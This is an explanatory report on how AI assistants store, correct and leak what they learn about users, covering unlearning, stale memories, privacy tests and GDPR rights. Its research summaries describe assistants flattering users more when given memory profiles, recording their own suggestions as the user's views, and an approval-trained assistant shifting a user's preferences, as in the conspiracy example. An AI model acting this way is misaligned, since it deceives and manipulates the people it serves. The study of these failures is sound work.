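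The cleanest correction is to retrain the model without the unwanted data. For a large language model, this can take weeks or months, according to *QUAIL* (2026), so no company could do it each time a user changed their diet. A small personal model is much easier to retrain. With reward factorization, for example, the system could quickly re-estimate the user's few weights without the choices made during the low-meat period, if it had kept the dates of those choices.

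Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without fully retraining it. Someone first has to identify that data, which is difficult even for a song or a book. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, point out that a person who wants a model to stop reproducing a song doesn't know which training documents contain the lyrics. Their most effective selection method almost eliminated the unwanted passages, but it also suppressed passages nobody had asked to remove and made some models less capable. A preference would probably be harder to isolate, because it has no fixed wording to search for.

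Unlearned information can also return when a developer compresses the model through quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.43, both round to 0.4 and the change is lost. *QUAIL* found that with 4-bit rounding, which allows 16 values, more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value with or without unlearning.

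In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Content that the model no longer produced at higher precision came back after 4-bit compression. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. Later in 2026, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* reported a method whose forgetting survives compression much better, with comparable usefulness. These experiments removed benchmark material such as news articles and invented biographies, so they don't show how well unlearning would remove one user's tastes.

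A developer can also override what the model learned without changing its weights. The simplest way is to put "This user eats meat" in every prompt, which helps only while the instruction is there and the model follows it. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) corrects the model's replies using retrieved information about what to leave out. It reports strong suppression of leaks with little loss of usefulness. But such a system suppresses the unwanted information without erasing it, because it has to store that information somewhere to recognise it.

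### Letting the user turn memory down

Sometimes an assistant's memory is accurate, but the user wants it to rely on that memory less. Someone planning an unusual birthday dinner may want ideas that aren't based on what they have cooked before. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SteeM, a method that lets users say how strongly an assistant should rely on its memory of them.

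The method rates a reply's reliance on memory from 1 to 5. At 1, the reply takes little more than a topic from memory. At 5, it closely follows the user's earlier work and decisions. Huang and colleagues first tried asking for a level in the prompt, but four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly produced replies at levels 4 and 5 whether asked for low, medium or high reliance. An instruction such as "ignore what I used to eat" may therefore have little effect.

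Replies that relied little on memory were therefore hard to collect for training. So the researchers had a model answer first, scored how much the answer relied on memory, and then rewrote the request to ask for that level. They trained two small models on about 7,000 of these request-answer pairs, then used reinforcement learning to reward replies for quality and for closely matching the requested level.

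On the larger model, training reduced the average gap between the requested level and the reply's level from 1.57 to 1.13. Giving the untrained model a detailed description of the requested level reduced it only to 1.40. The improvement is modest, because a model that always replied at level 3 would have an average gap of 1.2 if all five levels were equally common. Still, when people compared two replies written for different levels, they correctly identified the one meant to rely more on memory 77% of the time, compared with 65% for the detailed description alone. The projects were simulated and covered only research and tutoring.

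SteeM doesn't correct or delete anything. If the user turned it down to avoid the lentils, the assistant would also give less weight to their nut allergy.

### Which corrections are possible

| User model | To replace a belief | To remove a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote | Reword the line | Delete the line |
| List of saved facts | Edit the entry or state the new fact | Delete the entry and the chat it came from |
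| Memory summary | Correct the passage | Delete the sources too, or the belief may return |
| Searchable chat history | State the new fact, though a search may still find the old one | Delete the messages and the replies that used them |
| User embedding or personal reward weights | Make new choices, or recalculate with recent ones | Recalculate without the old choices, if the system kept them |
| Weights of a general model | Override the belief in the prompt | Retrain, or use unlearning and accept that traces may remain |
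| Activations | Steer towards the correct value | No reliable method so far |

The last row is based on the experiments in which steering a chatbot towards a user's stated identity usually worked, but steering it towards "no information" mostly failed. Memory systems similarly learn new values much more reliably than they remove old ones. The user who has gone back to meat should therefore say "I eat meat again, so include it in dinner suggestions" rather than "Forget that I was eating less meat." They can then check the result by starting a new chat and asking for a week of dinners, because a changed meal plan is better evidence than the assistant saying it has updated its memory.

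## How do user models drift away from the person?

The user who went back to eating meat told the assistant so. People often don't announce such changes, and an assistant's picture of them can also go wrong when they haven't changed at all. Drift, the growing distance between a user model and the person, has four sources:

- The person changes and the record stays the same.
- The assistant alters a claim while writing it down.
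- What the assistant knows about the user pulls its answers towards the user's views.
- The assistant changes the person, and the user model may then look more accurate than ever.

### The person changes and the record does not

Suppose a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions breaking a leg at basketball and asks how to recover. They don't mention cycling this time, but next week's commute plan shouldn't include a bike. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict and tests assistants on 400 of them, in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In the easier cases, both messages concern the same attribute, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the harder ones, a change in one attribute undermines another, as with the broken leg and the cycling.

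Each case comes with three probes:

1. *A direct question.* Does the user still commute by bike?
2. *A loaded question.* Since the user rides every day, can the assistant write a bike maintenance plan? It passes only if it rejects the assumption.
3. *An ordinary request.* Can it suggest a commute plan for this week?

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the language models tested at the launch in May 2026, at 55.2% overall. On the easier cases, it passed 92% of the direct questions but only 30% of the loaded ones. A user who asks an assistant "Do you still think I cycle?" could therefore get the right answer and still receive the maintenance plan a day later.

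A memory system can find the new information and still fail. LightMem, one of the systems tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of loaded questions but failed 99% of those. When it stored the new message, it found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues responded with CUPMem, a prototype that decides how to update older entries when it stores a new message. It can keep an entry, replace it, mark it stale or mark the matter unknown. In the broken-leg example, "unknown" fits because nobody has told the assistant how the user now gets to work. CUPMem raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct and loaded questions. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem passed 32% of the easier cases and 43% of the harder ones, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro passed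 without CUPMem.

Scores have risen since the launch:

| System | Published | Score | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, history in the prompt | May 2026 | 15.7% | All |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, history in the prompt | May 2026 | 55.2% | All |
| CUPMem | May 2026 | 68.0% | All |
| Repair of draft answers | August 2026 | 73.6% | All |
| TRACE, with a Gemini model | September 2026 | 90–91% | Two of three groups of harder cases |
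| GPT-5.6 Luna, history in the prompt | November 2026 | 69.8% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Mem0 | November 2026 | 48.3% | All |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Goel and colleagues used their own prompts and judge in the two November tests. The 73.6% comes from *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), whose method corrects a draft reply before the user sees it. That method brought no gain on a harder set of cases written for the same paper. In *TRACE* (2026), a static baseline already reached 70% to 78% on the same groups, so the paper's own method accounts for only part of its high score. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT, about three quarters of replies correctly allowed for the passage of time, which suggests a similar level.

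A single outdated fact in the search results can make a system much more likely to fail a question. Mullick and Tüzün grouped their test questions by what the search had returned, and systems passed 75.8% of those with clean results but only 6.0% of those whose results included an outdated fact.

Users can see that an explicit entry such as "cycles to work" is out of date if they open the page that lists it. Otherwise, the assistant keeps using the entry. A $15 dinner limit that someone set as a student could still hide better restaurants from them ten years later.

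Learned preferences don't have to be updated by hand, but they can lag behind a user's current tastes. *UPSHIFT* averages a user's requests over all sessions, so after 40 sessions with one taste and 10 with another, the old taste still makes up four fifths of the average. Giving recent sessions more weight would make the average adapt faster, but a week of cooking for guests would then shift it as if the user's own tastes had changed. Either way, the user can't see how far the average has moved.

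### The record changes in the writing

"I'm leaning towards eating less meat" can become "User is vegetarian" although the user's diet hasn't changed. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested how often this kind of thing happens in two agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which save profiles, memories and reusable procedures between conversations. Each episode has three steps:

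1. Over five turns, a scripted user raises a claim without asking the agent to save it.
2. The researchers clear the conversation but leave the agent's saved files in place.
3. A new session asks three neutral questions, and a language model judges whether the claim affects the replies.

The study presented each of 100 claims in four ways: as a passing opinion, a note to remember, a fact about the situation, and a routine for future tasks. It also varied how the claim was spread over the five turns, giving 1,600 episodes per combination of model and agent.

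Across twelve models, the claim gained status in 51.4% of episodes, meaning that an opinion became a stable preference, an assertion became a fact, or a one-off instruction became a standing procedure. In 33.1% of episodes, the record no longer showed that the claim came from the user. Averaged over all the runs, the agents saved the claim in only about 47% of episodes, so the 51.4% can't be a share of saved entries and apparently includes some episodes in which they saved nothing.

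The user's phrasing strongly affected what the agents saved. Hermes-Agent saved 28% of claims presented as opinions and OpenClaw saved 8%, so the original remark about meat probably wouldn't have been saved. "Note for later: I'm cutting down on meat" is riskier, since Hermes-Agent saved 85% of claims presented as notes. OpenClaw saved 89% of claims presented as routines, such as "When we plan dinners, we start with meatless dishes."

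A saved claim can affect replies about other subjects. When later questions were about a different domain, the replies failed 13 to 23 points more often if the agent had saved the claim. For the user in the example, a remark about dinner at home might shape the advice on where to take a client.

Overall, replies failed in 71.9% of episodes with a saved claim and 45.0% of those without one. The new session had no access to unsaved claims, so the failures in the second group must come from the questions or the model's own tendencies. Memory could therefore explain at most the 27-point gap between the groups, and perhaps less, since a model may be more likely both to save and to repeat claims it treats as plausible.

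*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) traces the loss of hedges to the step where a language model condenses a conversation into facts. When four models did this for the memory system Mem0, each dropped the hedge from at least four of five test statements. A store that kept every message word for word preserved the hedges.

Assistants can also attribute their own ideas to users. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents had stored about proposals that the user never acknowledged. Between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user. For example, an assistant might suggest eating meat only at weekends, get no reply, and record the plan as the user's.

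A learned preference isn't stored in words, so rewording can't distort it, but it also can't preserve a person's qualifiers. A click on a lentil recipe looks the same whether the person is committed or merely curious. When a preference is written as a sentence, the user can see that "leaning towards" is missing and put it back.

### The assistant leans towards the user

Even an accurate user model can make an assistant's answers worse. Researchers at MIT and Penn State measured whether memory increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*). In their study, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

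To measure agreement, the researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, all cases in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They rewrote each one as a question a student might ask, ending with a line such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
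|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Correcting the profile might not help much. The accuracy of a model's inferences about the student's personality made no significant difference to how much it agreed. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised agreement, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect such instructions matter more than the facts about the user. All five models date from 2025, and the most recent, GPT 5.1, showed no significant effect.

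The pattern was different for political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's chat history. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their views. The history alone made no significant difference. But when the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it had inferred nothing. This test used full chat histories, so it doesn't show what a memory profile would do.

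A more accurate user model can therefore produce more mirroring, but the flattery in personal advice doesn't seem to depend on the model's accuracy. Stored beliefs can also sway answers to factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a case where the user's stored memory supported the popular belief that Einstein coined a saying about insanity, which affected the assistant's answer about who said it.

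When an assistant mirrors a user's views, it can influence what it later records about them. If it agrees that meat is best avoided, the user may bring the subject up again, and the repetition makes a passing thought look like a settled view. In Mao and colleagues' test, spreading a claim over several turns raised the rate of later failures from 58% to 63% with Hermes-Agent.

A user whose profile is stored as text can check for this effect by asking the same question in a chat without memory and comparing the answers. The same check works for a user vector if the product lets people switch it off. But when a company has trained everyone's assistant on approval, the user has no version without that training to compare with.

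### The assistant changes the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier request or her present one, but it might also have caused the change. If its training rewards Alice's future satisfaction, it may earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by urging her to eat well, and she really does end up satisfied.

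Their formal model lets a person's scoring of events depend on a state of mind $\theta$, which the assistant's actions can alter. The usual goal of collecting as much approval as possible then becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(\theta_0,a_0)+r(\theta_1,a_1)+\dots+r(\theta_{H-1},a_{H-1})\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's way of choosing actions, $a_t$ is its action at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps it plans for. The score $r$ also depends on the situation, which the formula omits for brevity. The $\theta_t$ in each term means that the person as they are at step $t$ does the scoring.

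In a small example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob scores this at −100. It turns him into a believer, and from then on he scores it at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. Over three steps, the result depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose preferences count | Show conspiracies three times | Do nothing three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
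| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | 0 |

A system can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Suppose that changing someone makes their approval $c$ lower at first and $g$ higher at every later step. Over a plan of $H$ steps, the change increases total approval when $(H-1)g > c$, which for Bob is true of any plan longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If average approval is higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing it.

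The seemingly safer approach of judging by Bob's initial preferences fails if he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants. The assistant would then keep him believing in them, even if he began to have doubts. Retraining it periodically might not help, because a believer would ask for more conspiracy content.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences should count, including the three in the table. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the assistant, so the assistant can't help them become wiser than they would have been without it. A stricter version forbids any influence, which often leaves the assistant nothing useful to do. A system that considers only the person's next reaction can't plan to change their preferences gradually, but it may still serve clickbait, which pleases people once and then loses their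 trust. Developers could also pick one version of the person as the correct one, but someone would have to justify the choice. The last proposal allows influence only when every version of the person would prefer it to having no assistant, which in Bob's case again means the assistant can't do anything.

These failures correspond fairly closely to the two kinds of user model. A written rule reflects what Alice wanted when she wrote it, so it can hold her to a diet she has since reconsidered for good reasons. A preference learned from approval reflects how she reacts now, so an assistant trained on it can earn more approval by making her easier to please. Alice can at least read the written rule to see what she used to want, but a learned profile that has updated as her tastes changed will match her new tastes and look accurate.

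The evidence for this process is much weaker than for the others. Carroll and colleagues establish that an incentive exists, but provide little evidence of how strongly today's assistants act on it. In Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts, the system did find unintended routes to approval, but the published results cover the assistant's behaviour, not whether users' tastes changed. Jain and colleagues measured the mirroring of political views but did not check whether the students' own views shifted.

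### Expiry, history, confidence and confirmation

An expiry date works well for facts with a foreseeable end, such as a trip or a leg in plaster. A system can extend the idea to habits by giving each category of fact its own lifetime. But a fact's age doesn't reliably show whether it is still true. Suppose an old entry says that a user doesn't eat meat, and the user's latest message about food is either "I'm back to eating meat" or "I'm cooking meat for my brother." Only the first message cancels the entry. If both messages are equally recent and match the next request equally well, a system that ranks entries only by age and similarity must treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Mullick and Tüzün prove the general case. Expiry is also dangerous for a nut allergy, which should stay on record until the user removes it.

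Version history keeps the old value along with the new one, which helps when a user changes their mind twice, but a search can then return the old value by mistake. *StaleBench* (2026) found that when both versions name the subject of the question, a similarity search returned the outdated one 53% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Graphiti, one of the systems tested, marks old facts as invalid when it stores new ones, but its default search doesn't use that mark. In *EvalMem* (2026), cases in which a change was later rolled back were the hardest, with 47.3% of answers correct.

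When a search matches outdated text, MilaMem, the prototype by Goel and colleagues, can return the current version instead. To do this, it must first detect that one entry replaced the other, and it passed only 56.2% of their STALE probes. Old versions are still worth keeping, provided that the assistant doesn't treat them as current when it answers.

Recording confidence with each entry addresses the distortion that happens when the entry is written. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, has a suitable rule for writing entries: what a user "suspects/feels/plans" must never become objective fact. Keeping the original sentence beside the entry would also let the user check the wording. Mullick and Tüzün also use confidence to handle contradictions, keeping both values when the system isn't sure that the new one replaces the old. But a confidence score reflects the evidence at the time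 it was recorded, so it can stay at 0.9 long after the person has changed.

If a preference changes without leaving a trace in the conversations, the assistant can find out only by asking the user. Suppose a preference has a 5% chance of changing each month. After a year without a check, the chance that it still holds is $0.95^{12}$, or 54%. Asking every three months would keep the chance of error below 15%. In the study by Dash and colleagues, a typical ChatGPT user had about 32 saved entries, so checking them all this often would take about 128 questions a year. An assistant should ask about only a few entries, starting with those that it uses often and that would do harm if wrong.

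Asking a user to confirm a preference doesn't reveal whether the assistant caused it. If an assistant's suggestions have made Bob a believer in conspiracy theories, he will happily confirm that he wants more of them. A better question would quote the earlier record: "In March you said you wanted to eat less meat. Since then you've mostly chosen steak from my suggestions. Which should I go by?" The assistant can ask this only if it has kept the March statement, with its date and in the user's own words.

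## Which kind of user model protects privacy better?

An assistant that keeps dated statements in the user's own words can notice that the user has changed, but anyone who opened the record could learn in a few minutes about a diagnosis, a debt and a quarrel with a manager that the user mentioned in three different years. An intruder could break into the account, a court could demand the record, and an employer or a relative might read it on an unlocked laptop. But the user can also read the record, and can delete the diagnosis before anyone else sees it.

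A relative who opens a learned representation on the user's laptop sees only numbers. However, those numbers may encode attributes that the user never stated, and the user can't search them for information to remove.

### From a health conversation to a work email

The harm a disclosure does depends largely on who receives it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built this idea into contextual integrity, the view that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists the parts of such a flow: the type of information, its subject, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared).

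Suppose a user with type 1 diabetes asks an assistant how to fit insulin around meals. A month later, the assistant mentions the diabetes while answering a colleague who is booking hotel rooms for a conference.

| | Health conversation | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | A health condition | The same condition |
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The assistant |
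| Recipient | The assistant | A colleague |
| Transmission principle | Shared to get advice about meals | Passed on without the user's consent |

The email violates the norms of the first conversation, but the same sentence would be fine in a message to the user's doctor. Labelling an entry "sensitive" is therefore not enough, because the assistant also has to consider where the information is going.

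*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people who had an average of 147 attributes each. Models wrote messages to recipients such as doctors, landlords and financial advisers, and the researchers measured the share of attributes that a model revealed to the wrong recipient at least once. For GPT-5, the share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it wrote every message five times. GPT-5 had also labeled which disclosures were appropriate, which may have helped its score.

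Small risks add up because nobody can take back a disclosure. If an assistant independently reveals a fact with probability $p$ in each message, the chance of at least one leak in $n$ messages is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 1% per message, the chance is about 33% after 40 messages.

### Leaks from five memory systems

HEAMS includes a larger test of contextual integrity. Goel and colleagues loaded each memory system with personal details, then had an assistant write 500 emails and 229 chat messages. The assistant received search results from its memory before writing. Labels marked which details suited each recipient, and a message counted as a leak if it revealed even one unsuitable detail.

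| System | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful and leak-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3% | 34% | 33% |
| In-context | 69% | 95% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| Letta | 62% | 76% | 23% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 72% | 95% | 27% |
| MilaMem | 58% | 75% | 31% |
| MilaMem with a recall policy | 32% | 70% | 46% |

An assistant with no memory wrote a helpful, leak-free message more often than one with any of the five memory systems, unless a policy screened what the system recalled. Under that policy, a language model checked each memory that MilaMem retrieved and passed on sensitive details only when the task clearly required them. This nearly halved the leaks but lowered helpfulness by about five points. The messages also included 57% of the details that recipients should have had, down from 63%.

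Goel and colleagues took the labels from a synthetic dataset without checking them independently, and they didn't compare the language models' judgments of the messages with those of human readers. All five systems store text, so the results show that readable storage doesn't prevent leaks, but they don't show whether learned storage would do better.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives one reason to doubt that storing a user's preferences in a model's weights would protect privacy better. After apparently harmless fine-tuning, models became worse at telling necessary details from inappropriate ones in the CIMemories tasks. Developers also use fine-tuning to put a user's preferences into weights, so this kind of personalization could make an assistant more likely to mention a diagnosis in a work email.

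### Forbidding a whole category

A user can also try to keep information out of storage with an instruction such as "Do not retain the user's health information." Goel and colleagues tested twelve such policies, each banning one category, on 96 one-sentence facts about subjects such as health, money, pets and travel. Pairing every fact with every policy gave 96 forbidden cases and 1,056 permitted ones. A system couldn't score well by rejecting everything that looked sensitive, because eleven of the twelve policies permitted any given health fact.

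MilaMem cannot enforce a ban by itself. When a language model screened each fact before storage, at most 15 of the 96 forbidden facts (16%) got through, but the screening also lost 164 permitted facts (also 16%). Someone who bans health information might find that the assistant has also forgotten one in six unrelated facts, such as their dog's name.

Each test sentence concerned a single category, but a sentence like "I moved my flight because of my scan" concerns both travel and health. The screening model can only store or drop a whole entry, so it would have to either drop the flight change or store the scan with it.

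### Working out what nobody said

Banning health facts from a user model doesn't stop an assistant from inferring a health condition. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the fact that language models can infer personal attributes from text that doesn't state them. Later studies adapted its list of attributes, which included age, location, income and occupation.

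*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used a model to extract personal attributes from 240 synthetic conversations, an average of nine per conversation. The model's first guess was right for 80.4% of the demographic and socioeconomic attributes it attempted, and for 74.6% of those about mental health. It could read some attributes directly from the text, since people tend to state their age or marital status outright when it comes up.

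Memory can make such guesses easier by changing what users say. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users over 80 conversations each, with 24 attributes per user taken from US census data. Every assistant kept a record of its conversations, but only some could consult it while talking. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. The assistant later assumes the user works shifts, and the user confirms this and adds a detail, which goes into the record.

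By the later conversations, a model could infer more about users whose assistants had consulted the record than about users whose assistants had not. Removing the assistant's mentions of an attribute reduced later disclosures of it by about twice as much as the effect on the user's next message would predict. A pilot with eight people had results in the same direction, but it was too small to show how common the effect is.

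Users can't easily stop the model from inferring private facts about them. To correct a wrong guess about their income, they would have to reveal their actual income. Refusing to answer a question can also hint at the answer. Simulated users who had been told to keep their attributes private were more likely to refuse questions about health insurance if they had none. After a refusal, the model's next guess moved towards "not covered", which exposed some uninsured users and mislabelled some insured ones.

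### Why deleting the diagnosis may not help

Suppose the user with diabetes deletes every entry that names the condition but leaves a tax record listing insulin and glucose monitors. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this case. Assistants answered routine messages about hotels, meals and travel, and a second language model tried to guess the user's condition, religion or finances from the replies alone.

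The assistants had instructions not to overshare. GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive attribute, but the second model still guessed it in 21.0% of cases after the researchers subtracted the guesses it would have made anyway. When they removed the attribute's name from memory, the rate was 20.6%. The rate ranged from 13.0% to 33.4% across the five assistants tested.

The clues were often in helpful requests, such as asking for a fridge to store temperature-sensitive medication. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a fridge without saying why. Their figures may overstate the danger, because a case counted as a leak if any one of five replies gave the attribute away. The guesser was also told to look for private attributes, while a colleague skimming an email might never notice them.

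Checking entries one at a time can miss a secret that emerges only when they are combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one conversation contains the date of an appointment, another contains a booking code, and a third contains a public directory entry explaining that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. A user would see nothing alarming in any of the three.

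Yang and colleagues built 288 cases like this and gave the assistant ordinary tasks that didn't require the secret. The assistant repeatedly stated the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases across six memory systems, and in 22.9% when it had the full conversations. They then replaced the names and codes that linked one entry to another, but left the sensitive details visible. Where they could compare the two versions, the rate fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. Replacing the names and codes can also break links the assistant needs, and the assistant became less helpful on some tasks.

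When a model makes an inference from scratch each time, the user has no stored entry to delete. They would have to remove all the evidence or restrict how the assistant uses it, with a rule such as "Leave my health out of work messages."

A rule about replies can also interrupt the cycle that Kaneko and colleagues describe. They told assistants not to state or assume personal attributes, or ask users to confirm them, unless the user had raised them. This reduced what a model could infer about users to about the level without memory, and kept most of the improvement that memory made to the replies. Anonymising the stored summaries instead made the assistant much worse at following up on earlier conversations.

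### Getting personal data back out of a vector

Storing information about a user as numbers that people can't read doesn't necessarily keep it private. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to turn text embeddings back into words. The program recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and it could recover full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Memory systems often store such embeddings beside the text to make it searchable. If the user deletes a sentence but the system keeps its embedding, an attacker may be able to restore the sentence.

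A user embedding is harder to turn back into sentences, especially if it averages many conversations or is built from purchase records. But an attacker may not need to recover the text. In the experiments by Holmov and colleagues, a chatbot answered questions about a user from 128 numbers, without seeing the conversation. An attacker with those numbers and the trained model could ask it the same questions. Neither experiment measures how much an outsider could recover from a commercial assistant's vectors, so the size of the risk is unclear.

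Text memories have a less obvious weakness of the same kind. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who learns to recognise statistical traces that stored memories leave in a model's replies. The attacker could sometimes tell that a particular memory was in the prompt even though the reply never discussed it and would look normal to a human reader.

### Where the memory lives and who may use it

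Keeping a profile on the user's own device protects it from a breach of the company's servers. But Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on personal memory, says that most deployed memory systems rely on models that run elsewhere to summarise and search the stored information, so the profile may leave the device whenever the assistant uses it. The report proposes that small local models handle sensitive work and use larger ones only with the user's explicit permission. Even then, a relative could pick up the device and read the profile, and the assistant could still reveal that the user takes medication by asking a colleague for a fridge to store it in.

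The workshop's main proposal is a portable memory that the user governs and several assistants can consult. It would work like this:

1. The store keeps readable entries with their date, source, category and confidence, and separates what the user said from what a model inferred.
2. An app asks for information for a particular purpose, and the system checks which categories the user has opened to it.
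3. A program selects the minimum that the task needs and removes the rest.
4. A log records which app saw what, and the user can withdraw access at any time.

A family that moves house could let a new clinic see a child's vaccination record without sharing the rest of the child's health history. But withdrawing access doesn't delete what an app has already received. Yang and colleagues' cases also show a weakness in permission by category, since the date, the code and the directory entry might all belong to categories the user has agreed to share.

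Earlier attempts at user-held storage struggled because people had to run it themselves and few apps supported it. Stanford HAI argues that people can now express permissions more easily in ordinary language. The report does not measure whether the design reduces leaks, and a single store of data about a person's whole life would be an unusually attractive target for attackers.

Keeping a separate memory for each project is simpler. If the health conversation and the conference belong to different projects, the assistant can't draw on one while writing about the other. This separation is needed because assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have usually added the same list of memories to every conversation, according to *PersistBench* (2026). *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that PersistBench found a median failure rate of 53% for memories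 leaking into unrelated subjects.

Separating projects doesn't stop an assistant from revealing information to the wrong recipient within a project. A salary negotiation and a team newsletter can both belong to a project called "Work", so details from one could end up in the other. In Fu, Qin and colleagues' *CI-Work*, a test of workplace assistants, models revealed sensitive material in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Separation also gets in the way when the user wants information from one project used in another, for instance when a conference hotel needs to provide a fridge.

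Monteiro and colleagues found in interviews that users particularly distrust advertisers, a concern that limits on advertisers would address. OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on the context of conversations. Forbidding the company to share profiles would keep the entries from advertisers, but the company could still use them to choose who sees an advertisement. If it showed an advertisement for glucose monitors only to people it believed had diabetes, the advertiser could learn that a person who clicked may have the disease. A stronger rule would forbid using health information, including anything the assistant inferred, to select advertisements. Users would still need someone outside the company to check that it obeys the rule, because neither a memory page nor a vector shows them why they see a particular advertisement.

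### Which harms remain

| Harm | Readable profile | Learned representation |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider opens the store | Leaves it: the entries are in plain language | Reduces it for casual readers, but not for someone who can decode the numbers |
| The store holds a fact the user wants gone | Reduces it: the user can find and delete the entry | Leaves it: the user can't see the fact |
| The assistant infers something the user never said | Leaves it, but the user can check any inference that the system writes down | Leaves it, and hides the inference |
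| The assistant tells the wrong person | Leaves it, but a policy can screen each entry | Leaves it, with no separate entries to screen |
| The company uses the information for advertising | Leaves it | Leaves it |

A readable profile gives the user more protection, provided that the system screens what it recalls. Its greatest weakness is that other people can read it, but passwords, encryption and short retention periods help with that. The weakness of a learned representation is that the user can't find out what it contains, and this has no comparable remedy, since securing the vector doesn't make it readable. A learned representation could reasonably be the better choice for someone who lives with the person they most need to hide from, though having no memory at all may be safest for them.

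## What rights do people have over what an assistant infers?

A user who can't find out what a vector contains can still demand an answer from the company that holds it. Even when a profile is readable, editing it won't settle every dispute. Suppose a 34-year-old teacher plans lessons with an assistant, asks it about homework and school trips, and finds that it now treats her as a child. It won't suggest wine for a staff dinner, and her settings page shows "Probably under 18".

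Suppose an assistant labels a teacher as under 18 because she asks about homework. The company has a good reason not to let her simply delete the label, because a 15-year-old could then delete it too. Her word conflicts with the company's evidence, so she contests the label by giving a reason ("I ask about homework because I set it"), and the company has to answer. If they still disagree, she can go to someone with the power to order a change.

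Such disputes would be common even if the system were fairly accurate. Among 10,000 users, 500 of them minors, a system that flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults would flag 450 minors and 475 adults, so more than half of the people it labels as minors would be adults. The company could ask everyone it flags for an identity document, but then the teacher would have to hand over more personal data to correct a guess she never asked for.

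### What European law offers her

The GDPR covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It gives the teacher several rights:

| Right | What she could ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of her data, including the label, and any available information about its source | The company can protect trade secrets and other people's data |
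| Correction (Article 16) | "Adult" in place of "under 18", or her own statement added to the record | The company can ask for reasonable evidence |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion of the label | Applies only on certain grounds, such as unlawful use |
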